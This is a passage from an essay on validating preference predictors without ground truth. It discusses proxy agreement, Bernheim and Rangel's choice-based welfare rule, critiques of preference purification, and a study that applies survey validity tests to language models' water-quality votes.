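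| Number of proxies, all giving a yes | Probability of yes if the proxies are independent | Probability of yes with a 30% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 66% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 68% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 56% |

The third column falls because imperfect proxies seldom agree completely unless something makes them. The flaw would make all five proxies give a yes every time, whereas without it they would do so only 33% of the time even when yes was correct. Three yeses should therefore raise the researchers' probability of the flaw from 30% to 62%, and five yeses should raise it to 72%. On these assumptions, they would learn more from a disagreement, because four yeses and one no would prove that the flaw was absent and return the odds that yes is correct to 64 to 1.

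Even the 98.5% depends on calling the proxies "80% reliable", which assumes there are correct answers to measure them against. The three-year answers are 100% reliable if the three-year state is the correct idealization, but 70% reliable if the three-month state is, because the two sets of answers agree on 70 of the hundred questions. Choosing between these figures requires a theory of idealization.

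Agreement between two proxies can show only how well each detects whatever the two have in common. Two independent proxies that were each right about this common factor 80% of the time would agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions (0.8² + 0.2²), so someone who observed 68% agreement could work back to 80%. The common factor might be the ideal verdict, or it might be what people think an interviewer would like to hear.

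### Pollen, dust and a piece of the Sphinx

Schupbach thinks Wimsatt's requirement of independent failure is too strict for much of science. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen moving in water. To check whether the motion was peculiar to the large, cylindrical pollen he was using, he tried pollen from other plants. He then saw the same motion in minerals, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that a vital force in the pollen caused it. These experiments were not independent in Wimsatt's sense, because a fault in the water or in the way Brown suspended the particles could have spoiled them all. Scientists still treated them as usefully different and later cited them as evidence for molecules.

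Schupbach argues that we should look at which explanations the methods can tell apart. Each of Brown's experiments was useful because its result could have supported a rival explanation. Biologists did something similar with the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that appeared in early electron micrographs of bacteria. They varied how they prepared the samples, found that the structure appeared only with some preparations, and concluded that the preparation was creating it.

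Researchers would do better to test rival explanations than to simply add more proxies. Suppose a briefing, a second interview and a questionnaire completed calmly all lead people to answer "sell". They may just be giving strangers the answer that sounds sensible. Another questionnaire would not test this, but the researchers could check whether the same people stop paying for storage. If most of them kept paying, the researchers would have reason to doubt all three proxies.

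The method works less well as the qualifying conditions become more ideal. Any set of real proxies may agree because the people who answered were only ordinarily well informed, and would have answered differently if they had known everything. Researchers can't test this explanation the way Brown did when he replaced pollen with stone, because they can't find a fully informed widower to add to the sample.

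### A rule that requires unanimity

Economists have turned the search for agreement into an explicit rule. They usually infer that someone is better off with *x* than with *y* from the fact that she chooses it. This fails if her choice changes with the time of asking or with which option is the default. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to rely on the choices that don't conflict. They describe each situation by the set of available options, *X*, and an *ancillary condition*, *d*, a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to welfare. If *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options she is willing to choose there, then

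*x* ranks above *y* exactly when *y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) in every admitted situation where both are available.

In other words, she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*, under any condition that the evaluator admits.

The rule can produce a sensible ranking from inconsistent choices. Suppose a man would rather lend his piano to a niece than sell it, rather sell it than store it, and rather store it than lend it. If he could do any of the three, he would lend it. His choices between pairs form a cycle, but the rule still ranks lending above selling and selling above storing. It leaves lending and storing unranked, because he sometimes chooses each when the other is available. No option ranks above lending, so it is a reasonable recommendation. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule's rankings never form a cycle, as long as the admitted situations include every finite set of options. They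 also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice made in an admitted situation.

When the rule is applied to the bereaved, with three months and three years as the admitted conditions, it gives an answer to the 70 questions on which the answers at those two times agree. The predictors F and G each match 65 of these answers, so they tie. The other 30 questions have no correct answer under the rule, and they are the only ones on which F and G perform differently.

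Excluding conditions can increase agreement, but adding them can't. If the researchers also asked people in the week of the funeral, some of the 70 agreed answers would probably change, and all 30 disputes would remain. When the researchers instead corrected the answers that relied on a wrong storage cost, and then those that relied on a bad forecast, the number of agreed questions rose to 90 and F took the lead.

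The rule also suggests scoring predictors differently, since the best response to a disputed question may be to report that the person's answers conflict. A third predictor that matched only 60 of the 70 agreed answers but correctly marked 25 of the 30 disputes might be more useful to the widower's daughter than F or G, because she would at least know that her father's answer depends on when someone asks him.

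### Who decides which conditions to admit?

For most of their paper, Bernheim and Rangel take the admitted conditions as given. They discuss someone who chooses one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people trust the advance choice because it is free of temptation, and others trust the later one because the reward is easier to appreciate when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy" and recommend keeping both choices and accepting the conflict.

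They consider several ways to reduce such conflicts. One is to ask people which of their choices should count, but their answer is another choice made under some condition. Another is to use whatever a person chooses most often. But an analyst can add conditions at will, so the count means little, and a rare condition may be the best one for making a decision. A third is to keep only the situations in which a person's choices are consistent with each other. Any single choice is consistent with itself, so someone would have to decide how many choices to examine together.

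Bernheim and Rangel prefer to exclude choices that people make while mistaken about their options. Suppose someone chooses one option after hearing a full description and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we should go by the first choice. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking the wrong way, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. For people with severe dementia, whose choices may all be suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of otherwise similar people who can still decide. Many predictors for incapacitated patients use the same approach.

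Like Sobel's argument from accurate forecasts, this covers mistakes about storage costs but not grief itself. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish conditions of experience, such as the colour of a car, from conditions of choice, such as the time of choosing. Conditions of experience stay the same if somebody else makes the decision. Grief seems to be both, because the widower is grieving when he decides and will also be grieving when he comes home to the empty corner. The daughter should take his later grief into account whoever decides, but it is still unclear whether his grief when he decides makes his answer count for less.

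Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the broader practice of removing supposed errors from people's choices to find what they really prefer. They think this practice treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has given a reason to believe in such an agent. They call Bernheim and Rangel's rule "rather unhelpful" until someone excludes the suspect choices, and regard it as similar to this practice once someone does.

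Their best argument compares two imaginary men. Joe is an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, the memory of a supercomputer and Gandhi's self-control. If SuperReasoner's reasons don't determine whether cake or fruit is better overall, he makes no error by taking whichever attracts him at the moment. His choices would then depend on the counter as much as Joe's, even with every mistake removed.

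In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would typically sell it for $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug doesn't seem like a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But neither group misunderstood what a mug was, so it isn't clear which figure to correct.

The criticism is less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel than to economists who claim to recover a person's true preferences. Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choices, need no inner agent, and accept that some options will be unranked. But SuperReasoner is a problem for anyone who hoped that removing errors would eventually settle every dispute. The ten disputes left between F and G could involve people who understood everything at three months and at three years.

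*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the practice without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to *structural* rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together rather than how they reason. That may answer the psychological objection, but it helps less with the widower, whose attitudes could fit together equally well at both times. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which presents an impossibility result, distinguishes approaches by the principle they use to infer the preferences that should count from people's behaviour. Some require preferences not to vary with context, and others rely on consumer sovereignty. On the ten remaining questions, these principles conflict because the people really want different things at the two times.

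### Sixteen thousand votes on clean water

Economists often survey people about goods that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers, so they have no market price to check the answers against. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) argue that the validity tests economists developed for these surveys can also be used to evaluate language models on questions with no known correct answer.

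Several of the tests need no such answer. Evaluators can check whether the question is clear and whether a model might be recalling a published study (content validity), whether repeated runs give the same result (reliability), and whether different formats lead to the same conclusion (convergent validity). They can also check whether answers change in the direction that theory predicts, which Alexander and Kling call *theoretical validity*. Criterion validity, however, compares what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, and a language model never pays. The nearest equivalent would be to compare what a model recommends with what it does.

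Alexander and Kling gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each model had to advise a four-person household whether to vote for an improvement that would cost the household a yearly tax for five years. The questions covered nine combinations of improvement and region, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, and three household incomes. Each model answered every question ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes.

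The simplest test checked whether yes votes became rarer as the tax rose. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round runs, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that tax. The two newest models fell much further, Claude Sonnet 5 to 0% and GPT-5.6 Terra to 8%. The other tests compared the highest taxes at which the models would still recommend voting yes.

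| What theory predicts | What Alexander and Kling found |
|---|---|
| An improvement is worth at least as much as a smaller one it contains | One failure, small enough to be chance |
| Cleaning a watershed is worth less if the household lives outside it | True in all 33 comparisons they could score |
| Cleaning the whole region is worth at least as much as cleaning the local watershed within it | The two newest models always passed; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight comparisons |
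| Value rises with income | It never fell in 69 comparisons |

Many comparisons passed by default because the tax stopped at $3,000. Alexander and Kling also always listed "No" before "Yes", so they can't rule out that some models simply favoured the second option.

The newest models did less well when Alexander and Kling compared their answers with other evidence. On average, Sonnet 5's valuations were about four times those of the original survey respondents, and Terra's were about six times. Two statistical methods for estimating the valuations mostly agreed, but Alexander and Kling call this a weak test because both used the same votes. Changing the format produced larger differences. In an earlier round, when they asked Haiku directly for the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Yet it had recommended that a household earning less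 pay $3,000. When it could reason before giving a figure, its answers were 2.8 times as high.

### Do these tests avoid the charge?

Alexander and Kling acknowledge that consistent answers can be inaccurate. A model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income, reduced for distance, without considering anything about the river. It may also have learned from published economics which answers pass the tests. But if a model recommends paying $3,000 for something and also says the most worth paying is $1,500, at least one of those answers is wrong, and evaluators can know this without knowing what clean water is worth.

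This lets researchers reject a predictor without first deciding which answers are correct. If a predictor's answers implied that the widower would pay £40 a month to store the piano but refuse to pay £20 for the same storage, people who trust his calm judgment and people who trust his judgment in grief could agree that the predictor had made a mistake.

These tests still rely on a theory of rational preference, some more than others. Hardly anyone would object to the price test. The distance test assumes that people care more about rivers near home, so someone who cared equally about every river could fail it despite being consistent. The income test assumes that richer people will pay more for clean water, which is usually true, but rationality doesn't require it. Alexander and Kling make these assumptions stricter by asking the models to advise a household rather than answer as one. They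 say that a person who breaks a rule about scope may only have limited abilities, while an adviser who does so has made an error.

The rules may not transfer well to keepsakes. By analogy with the water survey, a box of four hundred letters should be worth at least as much as any one letter in it. But a widower might pay a lot to keep one letter from his wife and nothing to keep the whole box, because he can read one letter on her birthday, while the box would remind him of her every day. To count this as a mistake, the researchers would have to assume that he could ignore the other 399.

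Theoretical validity requires answers to depend on factors that should matter and not on factors that shouldn't. It is uncontroversial that the order of the options shouldn't matter. But supporters of the three-month answers and supporters of the three-year answers disagree about whether the time since a death should matter. If a predictor's answer changed when the researchers told it that the funeral was last week, one side could count the change as a failure and the other as a sign that the predictor was working.
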